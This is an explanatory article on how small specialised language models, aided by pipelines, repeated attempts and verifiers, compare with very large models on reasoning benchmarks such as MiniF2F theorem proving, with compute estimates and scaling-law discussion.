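# Small Specialised Models Against Very Large General Models on Reasoning Tasks

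## The models, the pipelines and how they are scored

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually state its size as its number of parameters, the values set by training. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs a server full of specialised chips, while one with about 8 billion fits on a single graphics card. More parameters generally bring higher scores, but research groups keep reporting small models that outscore models tens or hundreds of times their size on one kind of reasoning task. These small models are trained for that task and often use search, checking programs or other models. Most are open-weight, which means anyone can download their parameters, run them and train them further.

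A typical claim comes from theorem proving. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, solved 84.6% of the test problems in the MiniF2F benchmark, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, with 671 billion parameters, solved 82.4%. The paper calls its model "80X smaller". Both models write proofs in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks every step. The test set has 244 problems, mostly from high-school competitions, and the models were allowed 32 attempts at each, so the gap is about five problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has since reported 86.1% for a prover with 4 billion parameters, roughly 167 times smaller than the DeepSeek model.

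A specialist is a model trained further for one domain or kind of task. A generalist is a model that its developer offers for all kinds of task and that nobody has trained further for the task under test. Lin and colleagues compared a small specialist with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is also a specialist because DeepSeek trained it for Lean. The small specialist did better, but this result does not show how a large generalist would have done.

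### Parameters and training

The larger prover has 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them to process each token. It shares the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, a general model. This architecture is a mixture of experts, which divides much of each layer into separate blocks and uses a router to pick a few blocks for each token. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), the router activates 8 of 256 blocks, and 37 billion parameters, about one eighteenth of the total, are active for each token. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B is a dense model, so all 8 billion of its parameters are active for every token. The larger prover therefore has a little under five times as many active parameters as the smaller one.

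Training comes in stages. Pre-training teaches a network to predict the next token in a very large body of text. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Supervised fine-tuning trains the network further on worked examples to imitate. Lin and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on correct Lean proofs. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the better ones more likely. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) had their model write 32 proofs per theorem and gave each proof a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Ren and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter prover by fine-tuning a small model on proof attempts from the 671-billion-parameter model.

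The later stages of training can take far less compute than pre-training. DeepSeek reports using 2.664 million processor hours to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 and 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A group that can't afford to pre-train a model can therefore still specialise one that someone else has pre-trained.

Lin and colleagues' 8B prover was also partly distilled from the DeepSeek 671B prover that it later outscored. They built their first training set by running DeepSeek's 7B and 671B provers at scale, and they used the 671B again, on 144 H100 processors, to produce examples of corrected proofs. Within each family, the larger model still scores higher. At 32 attempts, DeepSeek's 671B scores 82.4% and its 7B scores 75.6%, while Lin and colleagues' 32B scores 88.1% and their 8B scores 84.6%. The 8B most likely beat the 671B because a later training recipe, which drew partly on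 the larger model's proofs, more than made up for having far fewer parameters.

### One problem through a pipeline

A pipeline is everything around a model that helps it do a task: prompts, tools, retrieval, repeated attempts, checkers and the program that controls what happens next. Papers also call it a scaffold, a harness or a workflow. For example, a pipeline for proving in Lean that n² + n is even for every whole number n could have the model attempt the proof repeatedly and use Lean to check each attempt.

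The pipeline might start by searching Lean's mathematical library for lemmas about even numbers and adding the most promising ones to the prompt. The model then reasons in ordinary language before writing a complete formal proof. Lean checks the proof, acting as the verifier, which is the term for a program or model that judges whether an answer is right. If the proof cites a lemma that does not exist, Lean returns an error naming it, and the pipeline gives the model the failed proof and the error message and asks for a revision. The pipeline also has the model make other attempts at the same theorem from scratch, and at the end it chooses among the results.

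Real systems leave out some of these steps or reorder them. Lin and colleagues' prover does no retrieval; in its self-correction mode, it drafts a proof once and then revises it twice. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a larger pipeline around the same family of provers, which uses retrieval only when a direct proof fails and then breaks the theorem into smaller ones. In Lean, the final choice is trivial because any proof that passes the checker will do. Most tasks have no such checker, so a pipeline has to use a weaker method, such as a vote. Ren and colleagues gave 15 competition problems in ordinary language to DeepSeek-V3 and took the most common of its 16 answers to each, and 8 were right.

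A model together with its pipeline is a system, and most headline scores are for systems. The distinction hardly matters for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, which scored 84.6% with only 32 attempts and the checker, and gained about two points from revision. It matters a great deal for Orchestrator-8B, a model that Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained in *ToolOrchestra*. Orchestrator-8B decides which tool to call next, and one of its tools is OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, against 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code tools. The 37.1% is a fair score for the whole system, but it is a poor guide to what an 8-billion-parameter model can do alone.

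### Scores from repeated attempts

The 84.6% is a pass@32 score. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Counting this directly from k attempts gives a noisy result, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw a larger number n per problem, count the c correct ones, and average the following over all problems:

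pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. If one of four attempts is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, so a score is hard to interpret unless k is stated. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B solves 61.9% of MiniF2F with one attempt per problem, 82.4% with 32 and 88.9% with 8,192. The metric also assumes a way to identify the correct attempt. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs per problem from a code-writing model. The model solved 77.5% of the problems when unit tests selected the program, but 44.5% when the selected program was the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. Lean's checker identifies correct proofs, so a user gets the pass@32 result, but for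 a question with no verifier, pass@32 is an upper limit that the user has no reliable way to reach.

### What an answer costs

Claims like "80X smaller" invite the reader to treat size as cost. A rough rule gives the actual computation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token, so that

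operations to answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens.

Training needs a backward pass as well, which works out how to adjust each parameter. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the backward pass at about twice the work of the forward one, which gives

operations to train ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Both rules leave out most of the computation in attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. This omission matters little for short texts but matters more as texts get longer.

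To apply the rule to the two provers, we need the length of their answers. Ren and colleagues report an average of 6,752 tokens per attempt for the 671B model on MiniF2F. *EconProver* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a measurement of about 12,300 tokens for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B.

| | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 8 billion | 84 |
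| Active parameters | 37 billion | 8 billion | 4.6 |
| Tokens per attempt | 6,752 | 12,300 | 0.55 |
| Operations per attempt | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 |

So the small prover uses about 2.5 times less computation per attempt. Two rounds of revision, at about 3,700 tokens each, reduce that advantage to 1.6 times. The number of attempts can have a much larger effect. The 8B's best score, 90.2%, took 8,192 attempts per problem, or about 100 times the computation the 671B used to score 82.4%. Li and colleagues point out that comparisons of computation in this field usually count attempts and ignore their length.

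The compute comparison can also favour the small model. In the mode that skips written-out reasoning, the 8B prover scored 75.8% with about 500 tokens per attempt and the 671B prover scored 73.8% with 762, so the small one used roughly a seventh of the compute per attempt. Generalists tend to write far more. In *OEIS-Equiv* (2026), a benchmark of proofs about code, large general models at their highest effort setting wrote a median of 60,800 to 114,000 tokens per attempt, depending on the model. Even at the lower figure, a generalist with 37 billion active parameters would do more than 20 times the computation of one 12,300-token attempt by the 8B. A machine has to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory whether or not they are active, so the factor of 80 does apply to memory.

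A system's inference budget is the computation, tokens or money it may spend on answering. Budgets are hard to match when a model revises its answers, because it has to read its earlier failures as well as write. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found that a revision prompt carried 9,100 to 9,700 input tokens on average, against 115 to 146 for a fresh attempt. They tested two models without training them further, and at equal token budgets revision had no advantage over starting again. Token counts also understate the computation that revision uses. Leang and colleagues estimate attention work as ma + a(a + 1)/2 for an attempt that reads m tokens and writes a. On their figures for a set of college competition problems, a Goedel-Prover attempt with two revisions writes 3.5 times as many tokens as one without, and does about six times the attention work. For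 a fixed total of attempts, *OProver* (2026) reports the best score over all ways of dividing them between rounds of revision and independent tries.

Training compute is also closer than the parameter counts suggest. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Qwen3-8B, the starting point of the small prover, at 36 trillion training tokens and 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The same rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, so the small model took about half as much compute to pre-train. Reinforcement learning adds about 10 operations per parameter per token, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts as one forward pass to generate each attempt, another to compare it with a reference model, and a full training pass. These figures leave out the compute used to produce the proofs that the small prover took from the 671B model.

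### Four scores that would settle a claim

When a small system outscores a large model, the cause may be the small model itself or its pipeline. Separating their effects requires scoring both models with and without the pipeline. The grid below shows these four scores for the two provers, with revision as the pipeline and 32 attempts in every case.

| | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
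| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 84.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | not reported |

A component swap changes only the model (moving down a column) or only the pipeline (moving along a row). The left column supports the headline claim by a slim margin. The 8B's 86.7% can't be compared with a matching 671B score, because Lin and colleagues used the 671B to make their correction data but don't report its benchmark score with revision. The 8B would keep its lead if revision added two points to the 671B's score, but would lose it if revision added five.

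Many papers test only two of the four combinations of model and pipeline, often the small model with its pipeline and the large model without one. The difference between those two scores combines the effect of the model with the effect of the pipeline, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate them. *MechGeo* (2026), a study of geometry proofs in Lean, gave the additional support to the large model instead. It placed DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general model, inside an agent with two hours per problem, and gave Goedel-Prover-V2-8B 32 attempts by itself.

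Su and colleagues come closer to a full grid. These are their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, in per cent.

| | No tools | Search and code tools | Tools and other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 4.7 | 30.6 |
| Orchestrator-8B (Qwen3-8B after training) | not reported | not reported | 37.1 |
| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 21.2 |

Qwen3-8B gains 27.4 points from the full pipeline before any special training, and the training adds 6.5. GPT-5 gains from tools but then loses 14 points when it can also call other models, because it delegates most of the work to the smaller GPT-5-mini. A pipeline that helps one model can hurt another, so a missing score can't be estimated by assuming the same gain. The trained system is still cheaper, at 9.2 cents per question against 30.2 for GPT-5 with search and code tools, averaged over this benchmark and one other.

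Even in a full grid, a gap between the rows reflects training as well as size, because the small model usually has special training that the large one lacks. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data, may also inflate the score in any cell. A grid covers only one benchmark, so measuring transfer, meaning improvement on tasks other than those a model or pipeline was built for, requires a second grid on different tasks.

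## What scaling theory says about small models with extra computation

Pre-training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token on average. Loss falls so regularly as models and datasets grow that a short formula fits it well. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one:

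L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five values come from the fit. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text.

Under the formula, a smaller model can beat a larger one if it trains on enough extra data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would perform better for the same computation. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and outscored Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule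 of thumb, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that it gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that takes less computation to run use far more data per parameter. Qwen3-8B trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 4,500 per parameter. But extra data shrinks only the third term, so once both models have plenty of data, the formula predicts a lower loss for the larger one.

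That prediction is for the average loss over all kinds of text. If one token in a thousand belongs to a formal proof, cutting the loss on proofs by 0.5 lowers the overall loss by only 0.0005, so a model can be much better at proofs than another and still have the higher overall loss. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that a model can also reach a lower loss by doing much better on simple text and slightly worse on complex text. The formula also describes models before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and it predicts loss on single tokens, whereas benchmarks score finished answers.

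### Three ways for a small model to win

A small model can devote more of its limited capacity to one task. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version of this idea by training models on useful facts mixed with junk text. With seven junk tokens for every useful one and 100 appearances of each useful fact, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than without the junk. With 1,000 appearances, the reduction was only a factor of 1.3. The facts came from invented biographies, so these factors may not carry over to mathematics, but the results suggest that leaving out irrelevant text frees capacity.

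The AI company Zyphra took this approach with ZAYA1-8B, released in May 2026. According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), long reasoning traces made up 86% of the tokens in a 1.2-trillion-token training stage and 75% of the fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning, most of it on mathematics, puzzles and code, then raised the model's score on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, from 68.3% to 89.1%. The same training raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, from 70.1% to 74.2%.

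The second way is distillation, which trains the small model on solutions written by a larger one. Ordinary text contains few complete solutions to hard problems, and a larger model can write many. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with the third way, using more computation on each answer. For the third way, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used a search procedure guided by a 72-billion-parameter verifier. The distilled model was another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from its 671-billion-parameter R1. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, search scored 91.0% and the distilled model 92.4% with a single attempt. On the harder AIME of 2024, search scored 36.7% and the distilled model 63.3%.

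The two methods can also be combined. With search added, the distilled model scored 83.3% on that AIME, while R1 scored 79.8% without search. The difference is about one problem.

### Repeated attempts

The case for answering-time computation starts with simple probability. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

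1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a p = 0.1 chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of k = 32 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. A model that is right one time in ten on each problem would therefore get nearly all of them right, as long as something could pick out its correct attempts.

The calculation assumes that every problem has the same p. If half the problems on a test have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0, the score for a single attempt is still 10%, but 32 attempts raise it to just under 50%, and further attempts can't raise it above 50%. For a given average p, any variation between problems reduces the gain from repeated attempts, because 1 − (1 − p)^k climbs steeply and then flattens as p rises.

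Problems in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software faults where tests check each fix. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of being fixed per attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Across several tasks and models, they found that the share of solved problems kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. One would expect such a slow rise if many problems have a tiny but nonzero chance p of being solved on each attempt.

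### Picking the right attempt

A proof checker identifies correct attempts almost perfectly, but most verifiers make mistakes, and one that works well on easy problems can be nearly useless on hard ones. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If each attempt has probability p = 0.1 of being correct, a hundred attempts produce on average 10 correct answers and 4.5 wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer is right 69% of the time. More attempts produce more accepted answers without changing that share. With p = 0.01, the share drops to 17%. With p = 0, 32 attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one wrong answer that passes.

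A verifier's error rate also depends on which model writes the answers. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, first trained a verifier on human judgements of solutions by GPT-4. When they used it to choose among solutions by Google's PaLM 2, it often gave high scores to bad ones, so they trained another on PaLM 2's solutions. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring a verifier's errors again whenever the model that writes the answers changes.

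A system without a verifier can take a majority vote over its attempts. As attempts accumulate, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If the correct answer comes up 30% of the time and no wrong answer reaches 20%, enough votes make success almost certain. But if the correct answer comes up 10% of the time and one wrong answer comes up 15%, more votes push the chance of success towards zero, whereas a single attempt would succeed 10% of the time. Voting among verifiers has the same weakness when they share a mistake, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* warns against assuming that such votes converge on the truth.

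Liu and colleagues measured all three approaches on MATH-500. The scores are percentages.

| | One attempt | Majority vote | Search with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

For the 1-billion-parameter model, the verifier added about twice as much as voting did. These results are for the best settings, though. With some verifiers that Liu and colleagues tried, search did worse than a plain vote.

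### Trading size for computation

Snell and colleagues asked whether a fixed amount of computation does more good in a larger model or in longer work by a smaller one. Let the larger model have M times as many parameters, and let both models train on the same number of tokens. The larger one costs M times as much to train and M times as much per token of output. Since training takes about three times as much computation per token as answering, the smaller model can match the total if it multiplies its answering computation by

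M + 3(M − 1) × (training tokens ÷ output tokens).

The output tokens here are all those the larger model will generate over its lifetime. With M = 14, the value in the experiment, the allowance depends heavily on how many there are. The smaller model can spend about 258 times its usual computation on each answer if the larger model generates 0.16 tokens per training token, but only about 16 times if the larger model generates 22.

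Snell and colleagues tested PaLM 2 models on 500 competition problems. The smaller model either revised its answers repeatedly or searched with a verifier that scored each step, and the researchers chose the best method for each of five levels of difficulty. On easy and medium problems, the smaller model generally beat a model about 14 times larger that gave a single answer. On the hardest problems, extra computation during answering helped very little, and the larger model did better. Heavy use also favoured the larger model, because it left the smaller one with less computation for each answer.

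The comparison favoured the smaller model in two ways. First, Snell and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty using the known answers and 2,048 attempts at each problem. A deployed system wouldn't have those answers, and the totals exclude the computation used for the attempts. Second, only the smaller model could use search or revision.

The best-known result of this kind comes from Liu and colleagues, who reported that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on MATH-500. With a search budget of 512, the small model scored 72.2%, against 71.4% for the large one. On the 2024 AIME the small model did worse, scoring 10.0% against 23.3%, or three problems against seven. It also had help from verifiers, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters across the study, and from a 32-billion-parameter model that extracted its final answers from its text.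 The 405-billion-parameter model answered once, with no search. Nobody ran the large model with the same search, but the table above suggests what might happen. Search narrowed the gap between Llama's 1B and 8B from 24 points to 14. It also brought Qwen's 7B to within a point of its 72B, though MATH-500 was probably close to its ceiling by then.

### ZAYA1-8B

ZAYA1-8B is a more recent test, and it uses no verifier when it answers. The model is a mixture of experts with 8.4 billion parameters, of which 0.76 billion are active for each token, so each attempt is cheap. Its aggregation method, called Markovian RSA (for recursive self-aggregation), works as follows in the configuration with the highest scores:

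1. The model makes 16 separate attempts at the problem, each with up to 40,000 tokens of reasoning.
2. The pipeline keeps only the last 4,000 tokens of each attempt's reasoning, called its tail.
3. For each new attempt, the pipeline draws four tails at random, puts them in a prompt with the problem, and asks the model for one improved solution.
4. The pipeline cuts the new attempts down to their tails and repeats the third step once more.

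The reported score is the average over the attempts in the last round, so it estimates what a user would get, not pass@k. Aggregation raised the model's average score from 88.3% to 91.9% on the 2025 AIME and from 82.7% to 89.6% on the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Each test has 30 problems, so the gains are about one more problem solved on AIME and two on HMMT.

Washbourne and colleagues compare these scores with those of much larger models. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scored 93.1% on AIME and 92.5% on HMMT. GPT-5 at its high setting scored 94.6% and 88.3%. The small system beat GPT-5 on one test, by less than half a problem, and scored lower in the other three comparisons. The larger models' scores come from other developers' documents, and GPT-5's come from a DeepSeek report. None of these larger models, which all date from 2025, used the aggregation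 method.

ZAYA1-8B achieved most of its performance without aggregation. Its single attempts already outscored DeepSeek-R1-0528, another model with 671 billion parameters, which scored 87.5% and 79.4%. That strength comes from training, which used reasoning traces from larger models. ZAYA1-8B was also trained to combine several attempts, and larger models wrote the target solutions for part of this training. Models not trained to combine attempts gained less from the same aggregation procedure, though Washbourne and colleagues caution that those models also differ in other ways.

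To isolate the effect of combining attempts, one test let each attempt continue only from its own tail. With 8,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, this gave 82.1% on AIME and 75.0% on HMMT. Drawing on four tails gave 86.5% and 80.8%, even with fewer rounds. Both results are below what the model achieves with one long attempt, so aggregation improved on a single long attempt only when the individual attempts were also long.

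The best configuration generates about 740,000 tokens per problem. With 0.76 billion active parameters, that takes roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations, as much as a model with 37 billion active parameters would use for a 15,000-token answer. Long reasoning traces from strong models often exceed 10,000 tokens, so the small system uses a fairly ordinary amount of computation. This estimate excludes the computation for reading the tails, which contribute up to 16,000 input tokens per new attempt.

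Much larger token budgets helped on harder problems. On APEX-shortlist, a difficult mathematics benchmark, ZAYA1-8B scored 32.2% without aggregation and 51.8% with more rounds, more attempts and about 5.5 million tokens per problem. Extra computation helped more on these hard problems than Snell and colleagues found in 2024, perhaps because ZAYA1-8B already solved about a third of them in single attempts.

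### What more attempts cannot supply

Snell and colleagues tested extra computation on mathematics because they expected it to help most when a model has the basic knowledge and needs to draw inferences from it. Extra computation can't supply facts the model never learned, such as the side effects of a rare drug.

How much factual knowledge a model can store depends on its size. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies, in which each fact had a known information content. A random birth date, for example, takes about 16 bits. They worked out how many bits each model must have stored to answer as accurately as it did. After enough training, models across a wide range of sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. A 7-billion-parameter model could therefore hold about 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and English textbooks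 combined.

This figure requires each fact to appear about 1,000 times in training. At 100 appearances it falls to 1 bit per parameter, so a small model is most likely to lack rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a different, later measurement of about 3.6 bits per parameter, and an estimate that memorising every fact in the Wikidata database would take a model with about 1 trillion parameters. In all these studies, capacity grows with parameter count.

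A model's capacity to store knowledge depends more on its total number of parameters than on the number it uses for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than a standard model of the same total size would, although it used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. At that rate, the 671-billion-parameter prover from the previous section could store more than 60 times as many facts as the 8-billion-parameter model it was compared with.

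In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how often small models fail for lack of knowledge. They stopped reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters partway through a problem and had them continue eight times from the same point. If at least one continuation reached the right answer, they called the obstacle an execution bottleneck, meaning the model could solve the problem but not reliably. If none did, they called it a knowledge bottleneck. At knowledge bottlenecks, prompts such as "Wait, let me double-check" helped a little, while a relevant hint that did not contain the answer helped far more. Hints from unrelated problems had almost no effect. Knowledge bottlenecks were much more common in science than in mathematics. Smaller models ran into them more often and made poorer use of the hints.

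Eight failures don't prove that p is zero. When p = 0.02, a model fails eight times in a row 85% of the time. Lee and colleagues checked 76 points at which Qwen3-4B had failed eight times, and at 28 of them the model succeeded at least once within 64 tries. In practice, the ceiling consists of problems whose p is too small for the available budget, so a larger budget raises it somewhat. Even at those 28 points, hints helped much more than prompts to reconsider.

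The same study trained small models with FLyBy, a method that lets a model send a short question to one of three larger DeepSeek models. The larger models differ in price and aren't shown the original problem. Training began with 475 examples, built partly from 95 cases in which one question had turned a failing attempt into a successful one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, with larger rewards for cheaper ones. The test was 1,158 problems that Qwen3-4B solves at most a quarter of the time. Scores are percentages, and costs are in thousandths of a dollar.

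| | One attempt | Any of 8 attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8 | 21.2 | 1.33 |
| FLyBy-4B | 16.9 | 46.0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0 | 41.6 | 2.54 |
| FLyBy-8B | 22.2 | 51.8 | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43.6 | 56.9 | 6.26 |

FLyBy-4B beats the 14-billion-parameter model when one correct answer in eight attempts is enough, but loses to it on a single attempt. Most of these questions come with no checker, so the single-attempt score in the first column is closer to what a user would get. Reinforcement learning that strengthened the 4B model's own reasoning without outside help left the eight-attempt score almost unchanged at 21.6%. The larger models' answers were therefore essential, though they averaged only about 105 tokens. Adding one of these answers to the problem raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by just two points when it had to answer without reasoning, so they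 were not simply giving the solution away.

### Which tasks suit small systems

Theory favours a small system when the task needs a compact body of knowledge, the model has some chance of solving most of the problems, and a program can check the answers with little computation. The checker can both pick out correct attempts and supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Formal proofs, programming problems with good tests and many puzzles meet all three conditions. Competition mathematics meets the first two, and its known answers make training easy, but a user with a new problem has no answer to check against.

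A small model is less likely to match a large one on questions that depend on rare facts, or on work such as writing, where no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. Retrieval can supply some missing facts, but the model still has to use them well. Washbourne and colleagues tested ZAYA1-8B against Mistral-Small-4, a general model with 119 billion parameters. The small model scored higher on the 2026 AIME (89.1% to 86.4%) but lower on MMLU-Pro (74.2% to 81.6%).

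The results for FLyBy-4B divide in a similar way, even though it could call larger models. It matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro on single attempts at hard questions drawn from recent mathematics papers, at 6.3% against 6.2%, but scored 10.5% against 44.9% on hard medical questions.

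## Head-to-head benchmark wins and what audits found

Goedel-Prover-V2-8B outscored DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B in formal theorem proving, a field that suits small systems. Two studies from 2026 report similar wins in neuroscience and geology, where no program can check the reasoning. How much each win means depends on where the test questions came from and which model the small one was compared with.

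### Lean and the MiniF2F problems

A theorem in Lean is a piece of code. *Gödel's Poetry* uses a simple example, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem even_sum : ∀ m n : ℕ, Even m → Even n → Even (m + n) := by sorry
```

The code before `:=` states the theorem: for all natural numbers m and n, if both are even, then so is m + n. The proof goes after `by`, where `sorry` is a placeholder that a prover has to replace with steps that Lean accepts.

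Lean can't check whether the code states the theorem its author intended. MiniF2F's problems come from contests and textbook-style sources in ordinary language, and the people who translated them made some mistakes. Lin and colleagues compared some of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with human-checked translations from other collections and found faults in at least three. A 1981 problem defines a function f and asks for the value of f(4, 1981), but MiniF2F asks only for a proof of a general formula, which is a step towards that value. A 1983 problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for when equality holds, but MiniF2F leaves out the second part. Faults like these make a problem easier for every prover, so they inflate scores more than they distort comparisons between provers.

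The 244 test problems vary widely in difficulty. MATH, a dataset of school competition problems, supplies 130 of them, and the AMC, AIME and IMO contests supply 80. Ren and colleagues report that DeepSeek's 671B prover, given 8,192 attempts per problem, solved 128 of the 130 MATH problems but only 10 of the 20 IMO problems. The MATH problems, which make up over half of the benchmark, therefore do little to separate strong provers.

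### How the 8B prover learned to write proofs

Lin and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B and trained it in stages:

1. DeepSeek's 7B and 671B provers wrote a large set of proofs, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them.
2. The fine-tuned model and the 671B prover corrected failed proofs with the help of Lean's error messages. The researchers added these corrections to the training set and fine-tuned the model again.
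3. The researchers generated new problems of suitable difficulty and used them for a third round of fine-tuning.
4. Reinforcement learning rewarded the proofs and corrections that Lean accepted.
5. The researchers averaged the parameters of the trained model with those of an earlier version. They had also done this after the second and third stages.

The second stage taught the model to use error messages. When Lin and colleagues removed these messages from the revision prompts, scores fell significantly. Their larger 32B prover, given a longer context and up to five revisions, scored 92.7% on MiniF2F with 32 attempts, compared with 92.2% without revision and with 8,192 attempts.

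For the third stage, the researchers wanted problems that the prover could solve some of the time, because it gets no correct proof to learn from when it always fails and learns little when it always succeeds. When a proof failed, they used a Lean command to extract a step that the prover could not prove and turn it into a separate, easier theorem. Since the step may be false, they also added its negation to the training set. They created other problems by having Qwen3-32B write simpler ones when the prover failed and harder variants when it succeeded. Another model translated these into Lean, and general models voted on whether each translation was faithful and whether the problem was too easy.

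Translation needed this much care because earlier datasets were poor. People checked a sample of unsolved problems from one of them and found that over 80% were translated wrongly. Lin and colleagues trained their own translation model, starting from 50,000 translations by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It produced acceptable translations of 228 out of 300 test problems, compared with 161 for an earlier model.

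The researchers used about 46,000 inputs for reinforcement learning. For half of them the model had to write a complete proof, and for the other half it had to correct a failed one. The researchers again focused on problems of medium difficulty, keeping those that the model solved at least once but in no more than 75% of its attempts.

The last step, averaging, addresses a side effect of training. Late in training, the model did better on single attempts but worse with 32, because its attempts had become too similar. If θ₀ is a parameter's value before a stage of training and θ its value afterwards, averaging replaces it with

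(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ,

where α is between 0 and 1. A suitable mixture raised the pass@32 score, and giving more weight to the earlier model lowered the single-attempt score. Averaging therefore helps with the metric in the headline claim, and it may do little for a user who can afford only one attempt.

Larger models contributed at almost every stage of the 8B's development. The 671B prover's own training relied a good deal on DeepSeek-V3, a general model. Ren and colleagues found that general models struggled to write complete Lean proofs, so they asked DeepSeek-V3 only to split hard theorems into smaller ones, which a 7B prover then proved. Hundreds of the assembled proofs, together with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, were the 671B prover's first training examples of written-out reasoning. Some of a large general model's mathematical ability thus reached the 8B through the 671B. Lin and colleagues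 report no version of the 8B trained without DeepSeek's proofs, so we can't tell from their scores how much of its success depends on those proofs.

### A lead of about five problems

The 8B prover leads at every number of attempts for which both teams report a score.

| Attempts per problem | Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | Lead in points | Lead in problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
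| 32 | 84.6% | 82.4% | 2.2 | about 5 |
| 1,024 | 87.9% | 86.6% | 1.3 | about 3 |
| 8,192 | 90.2% | 88.9% | 1.3 | 3 |

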